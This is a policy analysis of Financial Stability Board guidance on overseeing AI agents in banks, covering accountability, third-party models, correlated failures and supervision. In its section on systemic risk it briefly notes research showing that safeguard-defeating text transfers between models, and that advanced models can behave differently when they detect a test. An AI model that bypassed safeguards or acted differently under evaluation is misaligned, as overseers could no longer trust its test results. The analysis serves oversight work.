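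More evidence supports tracking overrides, the cases where a person rejects the AI's recommendation. Gaudeul and colleagues found that participants overrode the fair AI partly to suit their own preferences among applicants, which a bank could discover by comparing overrides across groups of customers. The experiment gives banks a reason to make this comparison, but it did not test whether doing so changes anyone's behaviour. The FSB also wanted AI systems to learn from reviewers' interventions, but if a bank's loan officers tend to override approvals for foreign applicants, a system that learns from those overrides will acquire the same bias. The bank should check that the overrides were right before using them to change the system.

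The evidence on training is mixed. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington laboratory experiment in which bias dropped 13% when participants first took an implicit association test, which is meant to detect subconscious bias. This is promising for a short exercise, but participants took the test immediately before the task, and the experiment concerned bias in hiring. It does not establish that annual training would help a reviewer notice a false account number months later. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, telling people that an AI system might lead them to discriminate did not make them less likely to follow it. Practice on realistic errors, with prompt feedback, seems more promising than a general warning about automation bias.

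Training could specifically cover when to override the AI. In the same experiment's follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 volunteers, participants asked for better guidance on this. They also said that when their company's interests conflicted with their own view of fairness, they put the company first. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's own summary, recommends setting clear guidelines on overriding and giving decision-makers data on their performance. The approval triggers in the October guidance specify when an agent must ask for approval, but reviewers also need to know when to refuse it. For example, a bank could tell staff to reject any change to a supplier's account number that they cannot confirm by calling a phone number already on file.

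The FSB also recommended that firms assign staff who did not help design or develop a system to monitor it. Developers may be reluctant to report faults in their own work and may interpret ambiguous results too favorably. None of the experiments discussed here tested this separation, so the case for it rests on general reasoning about conflicts of interest. One drawback is that developers often know best where a system is weak. A bank can keep most of that knowledge by having developers write down the failures they expect and help create the planted errors, while other staff do the reviewing and report the results.

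Given the evidence on anchoring, reviewers could also decide a few cases a day from the original documents before they see the agent's recommendation. If each takes ten minutes instead of two, four such cases would take 40 minutes of a seven-hour day and leave time for 190 ordinary reviews instead of 210. A team of ten would decide about 800 cases this way in 20 working days. When a reviewer and the agent disagree, a colleague can find out who was right, so the bank learns about errors that ordinary review would have missed. Deciding these cases also keeps staff in practice for work they may one day have to take over.

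## Who is accountable for what an agent does

When an agent makes a mistake and the reviewer misses it, the customer still wants the money back and the supervisor (the public authority that oversees the bank) wants an explanation. In the June draft, the FSB assigned responsibility to people at several levels of a bank, from the board down to the staff who monitor a single system. It mostly left who pays to be settled by contracts and national law.

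### What the board and senior managers decide

The FSB gave the board and senior managers joint responsibility for the direction of AI adoption, and wanted the board to hold senior managers accountable for carrying it out. In some countries the board only supervises senior managers, while in others it also sets the general framework for running the firm.

The board's main tool is risk appetite, the total amount and types of risk a firm will accept to meet its goals. Risk tolerance sets limits on particular risks. For example, a board might accept up to £200,000 a year in losses from agents' mistaken payments, and require managers to withdraw an agent's access to payments if losses pass that level.

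A board can also prohibit some uses outright, such as the FSB's example of fully automated decision-making in critical business areas. But a bank could comply with that ban by having a credit officer click "approve" on each loan after four seconds. A board that wants a more careful review has to specify what the officer must do, such as open the applicant's documents before deciding.

The board needs regular information to judge whether its limits work. The FSB listed risk reports, audit reports and records of failures, along with measures of benefit such as time saved and how many staff use the tools. The measures of benefit are probably easier to collect, because software counts its users automatically, while someone has to look for errors. A board could easily get quarterly figures on the hours an agent had saved without ever learning how many customers it had paid wrongly.

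GFMA argued that boards should concentrate on strategy, risk appetite, accountability and effective challenge, and leave the technical approval of models to others. This is sensible for most uses, since a board that spent ten minutes on each of 300 AI uses would need 50 hours. Directors still need to understand agents well enough to question what managers tell them. The FSB described some large financial groups whose directors and senior managers attended AI master classes developed with universities and consultants.

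### One agent and the three lines of defence

Many banks divide responsibility for risk among three lines of defence. The business unit that runs an activity is the first line, an independent risk function is the second, and audit is the third. The FSB suggested that firms build on this structure for AI, or create a new one if it doesn't fit.

Suppose a bank's small-business division wants an agent that pays bills. A customer writes "pay the flour invoice", and the agent finds the invoice, identifies the supplier's account and sends the money. The agent runs on an outside company's language model and can pay up to £10,000 without approval.

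The small-business division, as the first line, assesses how much the agent matters, what could go wrong and which controls it needs. The FSB wanted firms to assess the risk before and after controls. This agent could send a customer's whole balance to a stranger if it had no controls, but the payment limit and a daily cap make the remaining risk much smaller. The division wants the revenue, so it has an incentive to understate that remaining risk.

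The risk function, as the second line, checks that assessment. It might find that the division tested the agent only on customers whose suppliers have very different names, and ask for harder tests. It also tracks AI across the bank, so it can see that three other divisions run agents on the same model.

Auditors are the third line and examine whether the other two did their work. A year after release, they might check whether the payment system enforces the daily cap and whether anyone ran the harder tests that the risk function requested.

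The FSB considered it essential that testing, risk management and audit remain separate from the development team, and that the people doing this work have the skill and power to challenge that team. Skill may be the harder condition to meet. If each of the three checks misses a fifth of serious faults, independently of the others, fewer than one fault in a hundred gets past all three (0.2³ = 0.008). If the risk function and the auditors don't understand agents and only read the test report, they will miss whatever it leaves out, and close to a fifth of the faults could get through.

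GFMA wanted the FSB to clarify that business units may test and monitor lower-risk uses without the second line, which includes the risk function. That would save effort on, for example, a tool that drafts newsletters. But if the business unit also decides which uses are low risk, it can exempt itself from scrutiny. The risk function could check a sample of those ratings without repeating all the tests.

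A bank must also decide how much of this work to centralise. The FSB described a global bank that found decentralised AI development too limiting and created a central group reporting to the chief executive. The group chooses which uses to pursue first, coordinates their deployment and ensures that divisions apply the same risk and compliance standards. Consistency is an advantage, but a group whose job is to speed up adoption shouldn't be the only one checking that divisions meet those standards.

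### Named people at each stage

The people responsible for a system change as it moves from an idea to daily use. The FSB therefore recommended that firms document who is responsible at each stage, for example in a responsibility matrix, and train those people for that stage. A matrix for the bill-paying agent might look like this:

| Stage | Person responsible | Power the person needs |
|---|---|---|
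| Choosing the use | Head of small-business banking | Refuse the project |
| Testing | Head of model testing | Block the release |
| Daily operation | Payments operations manager | Pause the agent |
| Change of model | Payments operations manager | Keep the agent off until tests are complete |
| Retirement | Head of system access | Withdraw all permissions |

The last column matters because a manager who is responsible for an agent but cannot pause it can do little except report the damage.

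MSP Advisory complained that the June draft kept banks accountable for AI they had not built, but never settled which named person is accountable. The criticism is partly right. The FSB did ask firms to record the responsible staff, but a bank can name someone for every stage and still leave nobody responsible for the agent as a whole. If the testing team passes an agent with a known weakness and the operations team never hears about it, each team's manager can blame the other. One senior manager should therefore be responsible for the agent throughout. An international body cannot easily say which manager, because banks' structures and national accountability laws differ.

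Some agents may have no responsible person. GFMA pointed out that business staff can increasingly build AI tools with little or no programming. If an employee builds an agent to chase late payments and then changes jobs, the agent may keep running with nobody in charge. The FSB also warned about "shadow AI", which staff use without authorisation and which will not appear in any responsibility matrix.

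### The "synthetic employees" proposal

The FSB's June draft ended its list of oversight steps for generative AI and agents by suggesting that firms adapt human resources controls to agents as their use spreads, "in a way that treats them as synthetic employees". The draft did not develop the idea further, but The Star's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026) included it in a short list of the draft's proposals.

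The analogy has practical advantages. TechInformed's *FSB calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* interpreted it as putting identity, access rights and the assignment of responsibility at the centre of how firms govern agents. Banks already manage all three for their staff. A new employee gets a login, a job description and access to the systems the job requires. Managers usually start the person on simple work and review the results before assigning anything harder. The bank changes the employee's access when they move departments and withdraws it when they leave. An agent needs much the same treatment. Employees also normally have a manager, and if a bank required one for each agent, it would quickly find the agents that nobody was supervising.

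The analogy between an agent and an employee fails on responsibility. A bank can discipline an employee who breaks the rules, and a court can hold that person liable. An agent has no legal responsibility and no money to pay compensation. Calling it an employee could also give its manager an excuse. A manager can sometimes fairly say that an employee ignored clear instructions. But people at the bank chose the agent's instructions, permissions and model, so an inquiry should not end with the explanation that the agent disobeyed.

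Sanctions don't work on agents either. Employees follow rules partly to keep their jobs and bonuses, which an agent doesn't have. To correct an agent's behavior, someone has to change its instructions, its access or the model.

Agents also make different errors than people do. If 50 employees read an ambiguous form, some will misread it and others will ask a colleague, but 50 copies of one agent may all misread it in the same way. An agent that handles difficult cases well may still fail on easy ones, which managers tend not to expect of an employee.

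Performance reviews need to change too. An employee who passes a three-month probation is the same person in the fourth month, but an agent may be running on a new model by then. An annual review would also come too late, because the refund agent that handles 4,000 claims a day would already have handled about a million.

GFMA objected to the proposal during the consultation. It accepted that some controls for agents may resemble those for employees, but wanted firms to focus on what they need for accountability, traceability and risk-based oversight instead of "framing AI agents as 'synthetic employees'". It objected more to the label than to the controls. GFMA was one of more than 120 respondents listed by the FSB, so its view does not show that the industry as a whole disliked the idea.

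In the final guidance, the FSB replaced the proposal with its warning that agents do not reason like humans, The Express Tribune reports. The removal probably affects banks little, because the FSB's June recommendations for identifiers and narrow permissions were separate and did not rely on the analogy. However, the new warning omits the most useful part of the analogy, the rule that each agent should have a manager, and banks should keep following it.

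### Outside models that a bank cannot inspect

A bank that buys its AI from a third-party provider is responsible for a system it may not be able to examine. GFMA told the FSB that most of the large language models financial firms use come from a few providers, which don't give the firms access to training data, testing methods or validation data. Without that access, the bank's risk function can test what the model does, but it can't check how well the provider tested it.

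The model may also change after the bank has tested it. The FSB warned that providers may replace a system's underlying model without adequate notice. They may also add AI to ordinary software the bank has used for years. Some international banks check suppliers' release notes for new AI features that nobody at the bank has approved.

The FSB wanted banks to begin with due diligence, investigating a provider before buying from it. Some banks ask for standard disclosures, with more detail for riskier uses. A provider may publish a model card, which describes a model's uses, data, biases and limitations. It may also hold a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI that requires an outside audit. These documents help, but a certificate for managing AI well does not show that a particular agent will pay the right supplier. The FSB acknowledged that model cards may not explain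 how to connect a model safely to a financial firm's systems.

If the model's provider won't supply enough information, the bank can test more, watch the system more closely or restrict it to less important work. It can also ask for a warranty (a promise about the product) or an indemnity (a promise to cover certain losses). The FSB called such measures "sub-optimal" and said a bank may decide not to use the model if these measures cannot bring the risk within the bank's limits.

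Banks secure notice of changes mainly through their contracts. The FSB wanted contracts to cover information and audit rights, data security, continuity and termination, and the banks in its case study added clauses on change notification. GFMA replied that banks may lack the bargaining power to get such terms. Banks would benefit from lower expectations, but the point is plausible, particularly for a small lender buying from one of the world's largest technology companies.

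GFMA also asked the FSB to recognise "shared responsibility", since cloud companies, model developers, the firms that assemble AI products and the banks that use them each control different parts of a system. A clear division of tasks would help, and the FSB says the British group that keeps the library of test scenarios has also produced a shared responsibility model for AI. But the customer chose the bank, not the model developer, and should not have to work out which company made the mistake. Even a bank with little bargaining power controls what the agent may do, because it can enforce the payment limit in its own payment system, whatever the provider's contract says.

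The FSB suggested that exit plans might rely on a return to manual work or on another provider, and it wanted banks to be able to take their data with them. GFMA warned that switching may be difficult, partly because major providers have their own guardrails, logs and control interfaces, which don't transfer to a competitor's system. A bank that changes provider may therefore have to rebuild its controls as well as the agent. It should test the agent on the second provider's model before relying on that model in an emergency.

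### A payment to the wrong flour supplier

A bakery asks the bill-paying agent to pay a £4,800 invoice from Hartley Mills. The agent pays Hartley Milling, a different company that the bakery used last year. The payment is below £10,000, so no person reviews it. Two days earlier, the provider had replaced the model without telling the bank. The new version is better at most tasks, but it chooses the wrong recipient once in 1,000 payments instead of once in 10,000. The agent handles 3,000 payments a day, so it now makes about three such mistakes a day, up from one every three or four days.

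The FSB's recommendations cover only part of what happens next:

| Question | Position in the June draft | Matters for contract or law |
|---|---|---|
| Who must detect the mistake? | Bank staff who monitor the agent, with independent checks | Whether the provider must announce changes |
| Who compensates the bakery? | A route to appeal and redress, but no rule on who pays | The bank's duty to refund the customer |
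| Who bears the final loss? | Warranties and indemnities as possible protection | How much the bank can recover from the provider |
| Who answers to the supervisor? | The bank, even for AI it did not build | Whether individual managers face penalties |

The operations team has the first chance to detect the problem. If it checks 100 random payments a day, it will find a payment to the wrong recipient about once every ten working days, and the agent will make about 30 such payments in that time. The bakery will probably notice sooner, when Hartley Mills asks for its money.

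Testing the new model would work much better. The bank could keep 10,000 old payment instructions for which it knows the right recipient, and run them through each new version without sending any money. The old model would get about one wrong and the new model about ten. If the bank had two weeks' notice and could keep using the old version in the meantime, it could find the problem before any customer lost money. Without notice, it could run the test only after discovering that the model had changed.

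Whether the bank must refund the bakery depends on payment law and the terms of the account. The bakery has a strong argument, because it asked the bank to pay one company and the bank's agent paid another. Other cases will be less clear. Stephen T warned the FSB that criminals will trick people into giving agents overly broad or misdirected permission to pay. He compared this with authorised push payment fraud, in which a criminal persuades the victim to send the money. If a bakery lets an agent pay every invoice it receives, and a criminal sends a false one, the bakery has authorised the agent but never knowingly agreed to that payment. Stephen T expected that debates like the existing ones about reimbursement would be needed for agents.

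The bank can then try to recover its own loss from the provider. Suppose the 30 payments totalled £120,000, the bank refunds every customer, and the recipients return half the money. The bank has lost £60,000. If its contract limits the provider's indemnity to £25,000, the bank still loses at least £35,000. The bank may get nothing from the provider if it cannot show that the new model caused the errors, which is another reason to record the model version in the agent's log. The provider might also argue that the bank should have compared the recipient's name with the invoice before sending the money, a check that ordinary software could have done.

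The supervisor will question the bank, and will probably ask why the payment system did not check the recipient's name, who accepted a contract that did not require notice of changes, and why the operations team took ten days to find the errors. If the invoice had been for £12,000, the supervisor would also ask who approved the payment. A name in a log may not answer that question, because criminals can impersonate people authorised to approve payments. Design Pty also emphasised this threat in its response.

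Authorities may also question the provider. In some countries, according to the FSB, they directly oversee outside companies they have designated as critical to the financial system. GFMA said the British regime for these companies could help banks get information, but noted that in other countries the rules for banks often do not apply directly to their providers. There, the supervisor may have to rely on the bank to find out what changed in the model, and the bank can only pass on what its contract entitles it to know.

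## Risks that oversight inside one bank cannot see

A provider that replaces the model behind one bank's bill-paying agent may replace it at 50 other banks the same day. If the new model causes wrong payments, each bank can find its own but won't know that the others are making the same mistake. Even with good oversight at every bank, the financial system can still be exposed to failures at many banks at once.

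The FSB, in *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), identified four AI-related vulnerabilities that could increase risk across the whole system, and it repeated them in the June draft. A bank's own staff can observe only part of each:

| Vulnerability | What the bank's staff can observe | What they usually cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Provider concentration | Which companies supply the bank | How many other banks would lose the same service at the same time |
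| Market correlations | The bank's own trades, prices and loan decisions | What other firms' models are about to do |
| Cyber risk | Attacks on the bank | Whether the same attack is working elsewhere |
| Model risk, data quality and governance | Errors, poor data and missing controls | Whether other banks' models make the same errors |

Most of the sound practices concern model risk and governance, which a bank's staff are best placed to deal with. Market correlations are the hardest risk for them to see. A trade or a loan refusal can follow all of the bank's rules and still do harm because many other firms are doing the same thing.

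### When every bank rejects the same borrower

Suppose three banks each wrongly reject 10% of sound borrowers. If their errors are independent, a sound borrower who applies to all three has a 0.1% chance of three refusals (0.1³ = 0.001). Out of 100,000 such borrowers, 100 would find no lender. If the banks share one model and apply it in the same way, all three can reject the same 10%, leaving 10,000 borrowers with no lender. Reviewers at each bank would see the same 10% error rate in both cases.

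In a 2021 paper on algorithmic monoculture, Kleinberg and Raghavan found that decisions can get worse overall when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, even if that algorithm is more accurate than the alternatives for any single user. In its response to the June draft, the AI Standards Lab applied this finding to banks that use a common algorithm to assess creditworthiness.

More accurate models can still leave more sound borrowers without a loan. Suppose the shared model in the example wrongly rejects only 6% of sound borrowers. Reviewers at every bank can now report fewer errors, but 6,000 sound borrowers find no lender, compared with 100 when the banks used separate, less accurate models. A borrower needs approval from only one bank, so when banks use separate models, one may approve a sound borrower whom another wrongly rejected.

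When banks share a model but have different cut-offs, a borrower rejected by one may be accepted by another. If the model wrongly gives a borrower a 5% chance of default, a bank that accepts anyone below 6% could still lend to them. The AI Standards Lab's claim that a borrower rejected by one of these banks is rejected by all is too strong in such cases. Even separate models are not fully independent, because lenders often use the same credit records. If faulty records cause every bank to reject the same 4% of sound borrowers, those borrowers will find no lender, however different the models are.

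Sharing a model can also prevent bad loans. Suppose each of three banks wrongly accepts 10% of unsound borrowers. If the banks' errors are independent, an unsound borrower who applies to all three has a 27% chance of getting a loan (1 − 0.9³ ≈ 0.27). If the banks share a model and so make the same errors, the chance stays at 10%.

But the bad loans that remain will tend to resemble one another, which matters more for financial stability. Suppose ten banks each have a 5% chance in any year that their model badly underestimates losses, perhaps because it overrates restaurants as borrowers. If the banks' models fail independently, three or more will fail in the same year about once in 87 years. If the banks share a model, it will fail at all ten about once in 20 years. The average number of failures is the same, but when the shared model fails, none of the ten banks is left healthy to take over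 the others' lending. The FSB warned in 2024 that a shock could affect firms with the same models and data as if they were a single institution.

### Providers that banks share

British surveys give some idea of how much firms rely on the same suppliers. The FSB reported in *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) that third parties implemented 33% of British financial firms' AI uses in 2024, up from 17% in 2022. The top three model providers accounted for 44% of the providers that firms named, up from 18%, and the top three cloud companies had about three quarters of cloud usage. Firms at the time rated only about 16% of third-party uses as highly material, so losing one would often have been an inconvenience, but the same dependence would be more serious if agents ran payments.

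A bank may not know that it shares a supplier with other banks. The FSB described a supply chain that runs from chips and cloud computing through training data and models to the application that staff use. Two applications from different companies can run on the same model, or on different models in the same cloud.

A backup plan can fail if both providers depend on the same cloud company. Suppose a bank has two AI providers, each unavailable 0.5% of the time. If their outages are independent, both will be down together for about 13 minutes a year. If a shared cloud company accounts for 0.4 of those 0.5 percentage points, both will be down together for at least 35 hours a year. According to DIGIT, the FSB included supply-chain concentration among the matters for firms to consider under the final practice on third-party risk. A bank can ask its two providers which cloud they use, but it can't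 find out from them how many other banks have the same backup plan.

Open-weight models, whose learned parameters anyone can download, reduce banks' dependence on one company. A bank can run such a model on its own computers and keep using it if the developer closes. However, banks that run the same open model will still share its errors, so authorities need to measure separately how much banks rely on the same providers and how similar their models are.

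The AI Standards Lab was particularly concerned about changes that reach many firms at once. It compared a flawed model update to the 2024 CrowdStrike incident, in which a security company's faulty update disabled computers around the world. A newly discovered way around a model's safeguards could spread the same way. The group cited 2023 research in which text that defeated some models' safeguards also worked on others, including models whose inner workings the researchers could not see. Models have changed since, but the research shows why buying from two developers may not protect a bank from a single attack.

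### How automated reactions add up

Similar trading agents can turn a modest fall in prices into a large one. Suppose eight funds hold the same bond, and each has an agent that sells if the price falls 3%. Each sale lowers the price by another half a percentage point. If bad news lowers the price by 3%, all eight agents sell, and the price is then down 7%. Other funds that sell after a 6% fall then start selling too.

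If the eight funds had chosen different limits, at 3%, 4%, 5% and so on, only one would have sold, because the fall would have stopped at 3.5%, short of the next limit. In the first case, every fund had a clear rule and its agent followed it, so a reviewer checking any single sale would have found nothing wrong.

Human approval could help a little by slowing the sales. The delay would benefit other firms, but a fund that waits while others sell will get a worse price, so each fund has a reason to approve quickly or to remove the approval step.

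The risk extends beyond trading. The FSB noted in 2024 that companies increasingly use semi-automated services to manage their cash, which may respond immediately to news about a bank or to a better interest rate elsewhere. If 500 companies each had £4 million at one bank and their systems all withdrew it after the same rumour, £2 billion could leave before the bank's managers met to discuss it.

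Defensive actions can also reinforce one another. Suppose a payroll company pays 60,000 workers from accounts at four banks, and a software change makes its payments look like theft. If one bank freezes its account, the company can pay through the other three, but if all four banks have similar fraud agents, they may freeze every account within minutes, and nobody gets paid. The freezes could also last too long if each bank treats the others' freezes as evidence of fraud and waits for another bank to lift its freeze first. Two agents inside one bank can get into a similar loop, but their common manager can stop it, and the four banks have no common manager.

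Even the kill switch, one of the controls in the June draft, can cause trouble if many firms use it at once. The FSB warned in 2024 that simultaneous shutdowns of automated systems could deepen a crisis. If prices look strange and the firms that normally buy a bond all switch off their systems to guard against a possible fault, sellers have nobody to sell to and the price falls further.

A fall in prices can do more damage when markets are already fragile. In *FSB Chair’s letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors*, Bailey (2026) described markets as vulnerable to a disorderly correction because of stretched asset prices and weaknesses in government debt and private credit. Selling by similar AI agents could worsen such a correction even if something else started it.

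AI could also make trading more varied. The FSB suggested that firms might use it to design strategies for individual clients, which would lead them to buy and sell at different times. It expected little effect on correlations if firms mainly used language models to draft documents and find information. The number of firms using AI is therefore a poor measure of the risk that they will trade alike. For example, five large funds that let similar agents sell bonds could pose more of this risk than 500 banks that use the same chatbot to write emails.

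### Evidence from experiments and from markets

The AI Standards Lab cited a 2020 experimental study by Calvano and colleagues, which predates today's agents. In the study, pricing algorithms that learned independently while competing with one another consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price, even though they did not communicate. This suggests that lending agents from different suppliers could settle on high interest rates without anyone instructing them to, and a reviewer at one bank would see only that the rates were profitable.

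The study used far simpler systems than current AI agents, and real lenders face new competitors, regulation and customers who negotiate. It shows that systems can coordinate without sharing a provider, but not how often this would happen among banks.

The AI Standards Lab also argued that testing agents one at a time reveals little about how they will behave together, because some group behaviour appears only at scale and in live conditions. It added that advanced models can act differently when they detect a test. It preferred a gradual release with caps on transactions, a restricted scope and automatic cut-offs, which limit the damage from unforeseen interactions. But each firm sets a cap only for its own agents, so 100 funds, each with a £10 million cap, can still sell £1 billion of the same bond between them.

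The group pointed to the flash crash of 2010 and the sudden fall in sterling in 2016, when interacting algorithms much simpler than modern AI agents produced unexpected instability in real markets. Algorithms were probably not the only cause of either event, but both show how quickly automated trading can turn a disturbance into a serious fall.

There is also some evidence that investors rely on a common AI product. The FSB cited a 2024 working paper by Cheng, Lin and Zhao, who found that ChatGPT outages were associated with changes in trading volume, in the variability of returns and in the gap between buying and selling prices. Outages help researchers study ChatGPT's effect on trading because they interrupt many people's access at once, usually for reasons unrelated to the shares those people trade. The finding suggests that enough investors used ChatGPT to affect trading, but it does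 not show that ChatGPT led them to make the same trades or that those trades made markets less stable.

In October 2025 the FSB concluded that there was still little empirical evidence that AI-driven correlations were affecting market outcomes. This is only mildly reassuring, because authorities had few ways to detect such an effect and firms have since given agents more to do. The concern rests mostly on reasoning about how similar systems would behave under stress.

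### What authorities measure and what they lack

The FSB's October 2025 report, which South Africa requested as G20 president, was an attempt to improve the data. The FSB surveyed its members and received 28 responses from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. A large majority collected data on adoption, mostly by surveying firms. Fewer than half did so annually and none did so more often, so a provider could replace a model several times between surveys.

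The FSB proposed dozens of indicators. The table gives a few of them, with the main gaps it found:

| Vulnerability | Proposed indicators | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Provider concentration | Critical AI services that depend on one provider; time and cost of switching | Few authorities assess which services are critical, and there is little sign that any study substitutes in depth |
| Market correlations | Firms using each major model; autonomy of AI in important markets | No direct measure of how models interact, and no stress-test results |
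| Cyber risk | AI-related attacks by type; incidents at providers | General incident data often do not identify the role of AI |
| Model risk and governance | Share of AI in firms' model inventories; trends in supervisors' findings | Supervisors mostly assess firms one at a time |

Inconsistent definitions make counts of third-party models unreliable. The FSB found that when firms modify a model from an outside provider, some report it as a third-party model and others as their own. Suppose ten banks adapt the same model and six report it as their own. An authority that counts third-party models will find four users instead of ten.

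Authorities also rely heavily on firms' own judgements of which AI uses are critical, and the authorities' surveys generally leave out AI providers. A model developer could probably provide a more accurate list of the financial firms using each version of its model than a survey of those firms would produce. The FSB encouraged authorities to engage with AI companies where appropriate, but many of these companies are outside financial regulation.

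Authorities have since made some progress. The British survey published in October 2026 asked firms how much autonomy they gave their agents, which is close to one of the indicators the FSB had proposed. But the published figures are shares of firms, so a small lender counts as much as a firm whose agents move billions of pounds. To judge the risk to markets, authorities would also need to know how much money the agents control and what would make them act.

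### Tools beyond the individual bank

The FSB wrote the sound practices for firms, not authorities, so one could reply that they were never meant to solve these problems. The AI Standards Lab partly accepted this division. It asked the FSB to consider whether monitoring of correlated behaviour belongs in supervisory or sector-wide work instead of in practices for individual institutions.

The reply is fair, but risks at individual banks and risks across the financial system affect each other. In the June draft, the FSB stated that responsible adoption reduces system-wide risks to financial stability. This is plausible for model errors and weak governance, but less certain for correlation between banks, because many careful banks following the practice on choosing technology could end up with the same model. In 2024, the FSB warned that models calibrated to similar risk standards can make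 firms' assessments more alike and amplify booms and downturns.

A bank's risk appetite doesn't solve this either. The AI Standards Lab objected that tying AI adoption to a firm's own risk appetite would let managers create as much risk for society as they found acceptable. The objection goes too far, since the FSB's June draft left firms' legal duties intact. But a board that accepts £200,000 a year in mistaken payments has considered only its own bank's losses. It hasn't considered what would happen if 50 banks made the same mistakes in one week.

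Sharing incident reports is probably the easiest improvement. In the bill-paying example, a bank that checks 100 random payments a day finds one of the new model's mistakes about once every ten working days. If 50 banks using the same agent pooled their results, they would check 5,000 payments a day and find about five mistakes. With the old model, they would have found one every two days, so they would probably notice the change on the first day.

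The FSB has a standard format for reporting operational and cyber incidents, called FIRE, which it thought authorities could use for AI incidents. It also proposed that firms notify authorities of material incidents at AI providers. But a single mistaken payment of £4,800 would not count as material, so those reports would miss a pattern of such errors until it had become expensive. Banks could instead submit regular counts of small errors for each model version, without customers' details, though these counts would still reveal a problem only after it had affected someone.

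Authorities can use sector-wide exercises to look for problems earlier. The AI Standards Lab suggested that the FSB's discussion of test scenarios cover a flawed update that reaches many firms at once. An authority could also tell 20 banks that the same model had become unavailable and ask each what it would do. If 15 planned to move to the same second provider, the authority could ask whether that provider had enough capacity.

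A similar exercise could begin to provide the missing measure of how models interact. An authority could give ten trading firms the same hypothetical fall in prices, collect the orders their agents would place, and add them up. If each agent tried to sell £200 million of a bond and buyers normally took £500 million a day, the orders would exceed a normal day's buying by £1.5 billion, which no firm could see from its own orders. The authority could then lower the hypothetical price and run a second round. The agents might behave differently in a real crisis, and attackers or rumours could trigger events that the exercise left out. But this is the most promising of these tools for detecting correlations, because it tests what firms would do together.

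Exchanges can also suspend trading when prices move too fast. The FSB suggested in 2024 that these circuit breakers could help with AI-driven correlations. They stop all traders at once under known rules, which gives people time to examine the fault and buyers time to return. They don't help the payroll company with four frozen accounts or a borrower whom every bank has refused.

Direct oversight of critical providers is better suited to concentration. An authority with powers over a model developer could learn which banks use a model and require the developer to release changes gradually. If three banks received the faulty bill-paying model before the other 47, there would be about nine wrong payments a day during the trial instead of 150. This oversight would not make banks' models more varied, and a well-run provider can still supply the same mistaken credit score to every bank it serves.

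The FSB noted that the major providers are located in only a few jurisdictions, so many authorities would have to rely on a foreign counterpart to inspect a provider or share what it had learned. The FSB is well placed to arrange that exchange, but it cannot compel its members to take part.

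## How voluntary guidance reaches banks

The FSB cannot compel banks to follow the sound practices. The practices affect a bank when someone it answers to uses them. A national authority can write a recommendation into its rules, which creates a legal duty. Examiners, who inspect banks for the supervisor, can ask about it. Other international bodies can use it in their work, and lawyers and auditors can compare a bank's conduct with it.

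Suppose a bank's agent pays suppliers' invoices, and nobody has written down when it must ask for approval. If the national authority makes these approval triggers compulsory, the bank is breaking a rule. If an examiner asks to see the triggers, the bank can argue that it doesn't need any, but writing some is easier than repeating that argument every year. If a law firm lists the missing triggers as a gap, the directors have to decide whether to leave it open. The bank will probably write triggers in each case, but they may be poor if its main aim was to end the discussion.

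### Two earlier FSB recommendations

In November 2015 the FSB set a minimum for total loss-absorbing capacity, so that the world's largest banks would have enough shares and long-term debt for investors, instead of taxpayers, to bear the losses if a bank failed. The minimum was 16% of risk-weighted assets from 2019 and 18% from 2022. (Risk-weighting counts a risky loan more heavily than a safe government bond.) In December 2016 the US Federal Reserve adopted a binding rule that required 18% from 2019, three years earlier than the FSB did. The EU put the standard into law in 2019.

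National authorities could copy this recommendation fairly easily, because it set a number, applied to about 30 banks and was an agreed international standard. The AI practices, by contrast, apply to every kind of financial firm, and the FSB said they are not a standard. An authority that wanted to turn practice 10 into law would first have to decide what "effective" oversight means.

Authorities took up the FSB's July 2023 crypto recommendations much less evenly. These covered companies that issue, trade or hold crypto-assets, including stablecoins. The FSB reviewed progress in October 2025 and found significant gaps and inconsistencies between jurisdictions. The FSB's work on international payments also relies on national authorities. The G20 endorsed a roadmap for faster and cheaper payments in 2020, but according to the FSB's *Further work by jurisdictional authorities and private sector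 necessary* (2026), a press release of 16 November, progress still depended on effective implementation by individual jurisdictions.

As with crypto, each authority will probably adopt the parts of the AI guidance that suit it. This is a problem for banks that operate in many countries. GFMA told the FSB that AI rules already differ significantly within some regions, even in basic definitions. For example, one authority might count any chatbot that can block a lost card as an agent, while another counts only systems that act without approval. A chatbot that needs approval to block a card would then need an agent's controls only in the first country.

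### How examiners can harden guidance

Voluntary guidance can still place heavy demands on banks. In 2011 US regulators issued guidance on model risk, the risk of losses from a faulty or misused model. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, called its version "Sound Practices for Model Risk Management". According to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), banks spent heavily on periodic validation, documentation and new organisational structures. Both the industry and the OCC indicated that people were applying the guidance more prescriptively than its writers had intended, especially at community banks.

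An examiner with a list of good practices asks about each one, and a bank that lacks one has to explain why. Other banks hear about the question and prepare for it. The cost falls most heavily on small banks, because much of the work is the same regardless of a bank's size. A $50,000 validation is negligible for a global bank but could cover much of a compliance officer's salary at a local one.

The Federal Reserve, the OCC and a third agency replaced their guidance on model risk management on 17 April 2026. According to the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), it is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The agencies made it shorter and less specific, and stated that failure to comply will not lead to supervisory criticism. The Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor still expected it to inform what examiners look for in model inventories,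 validation and monitoring. Both may be right, because examiners can still criticise a bank for managing risk badly, and the guidance will influence what they consider bad.

The OCC said the new guidance does not cover AI agents because generative and agentic AI are novel and changing rapidly. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell noted that the new definition of a model also excludes rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. A payments agent could therefore fall outside the guidance whether it ran on a language model or simple rules. The agencies planned to ask the public about banks' use of AI, including agents, according to the OCC (2026).

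The OCC filled part of this gap on 4 November with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners. Following a recent executive order, the OCC uses "super intelligence" to mean what US law already called artificial intelligence. The framework applies mainly to generative AI and agents, and covers ordinary uses such as credit decisions, payments and fraud detection.

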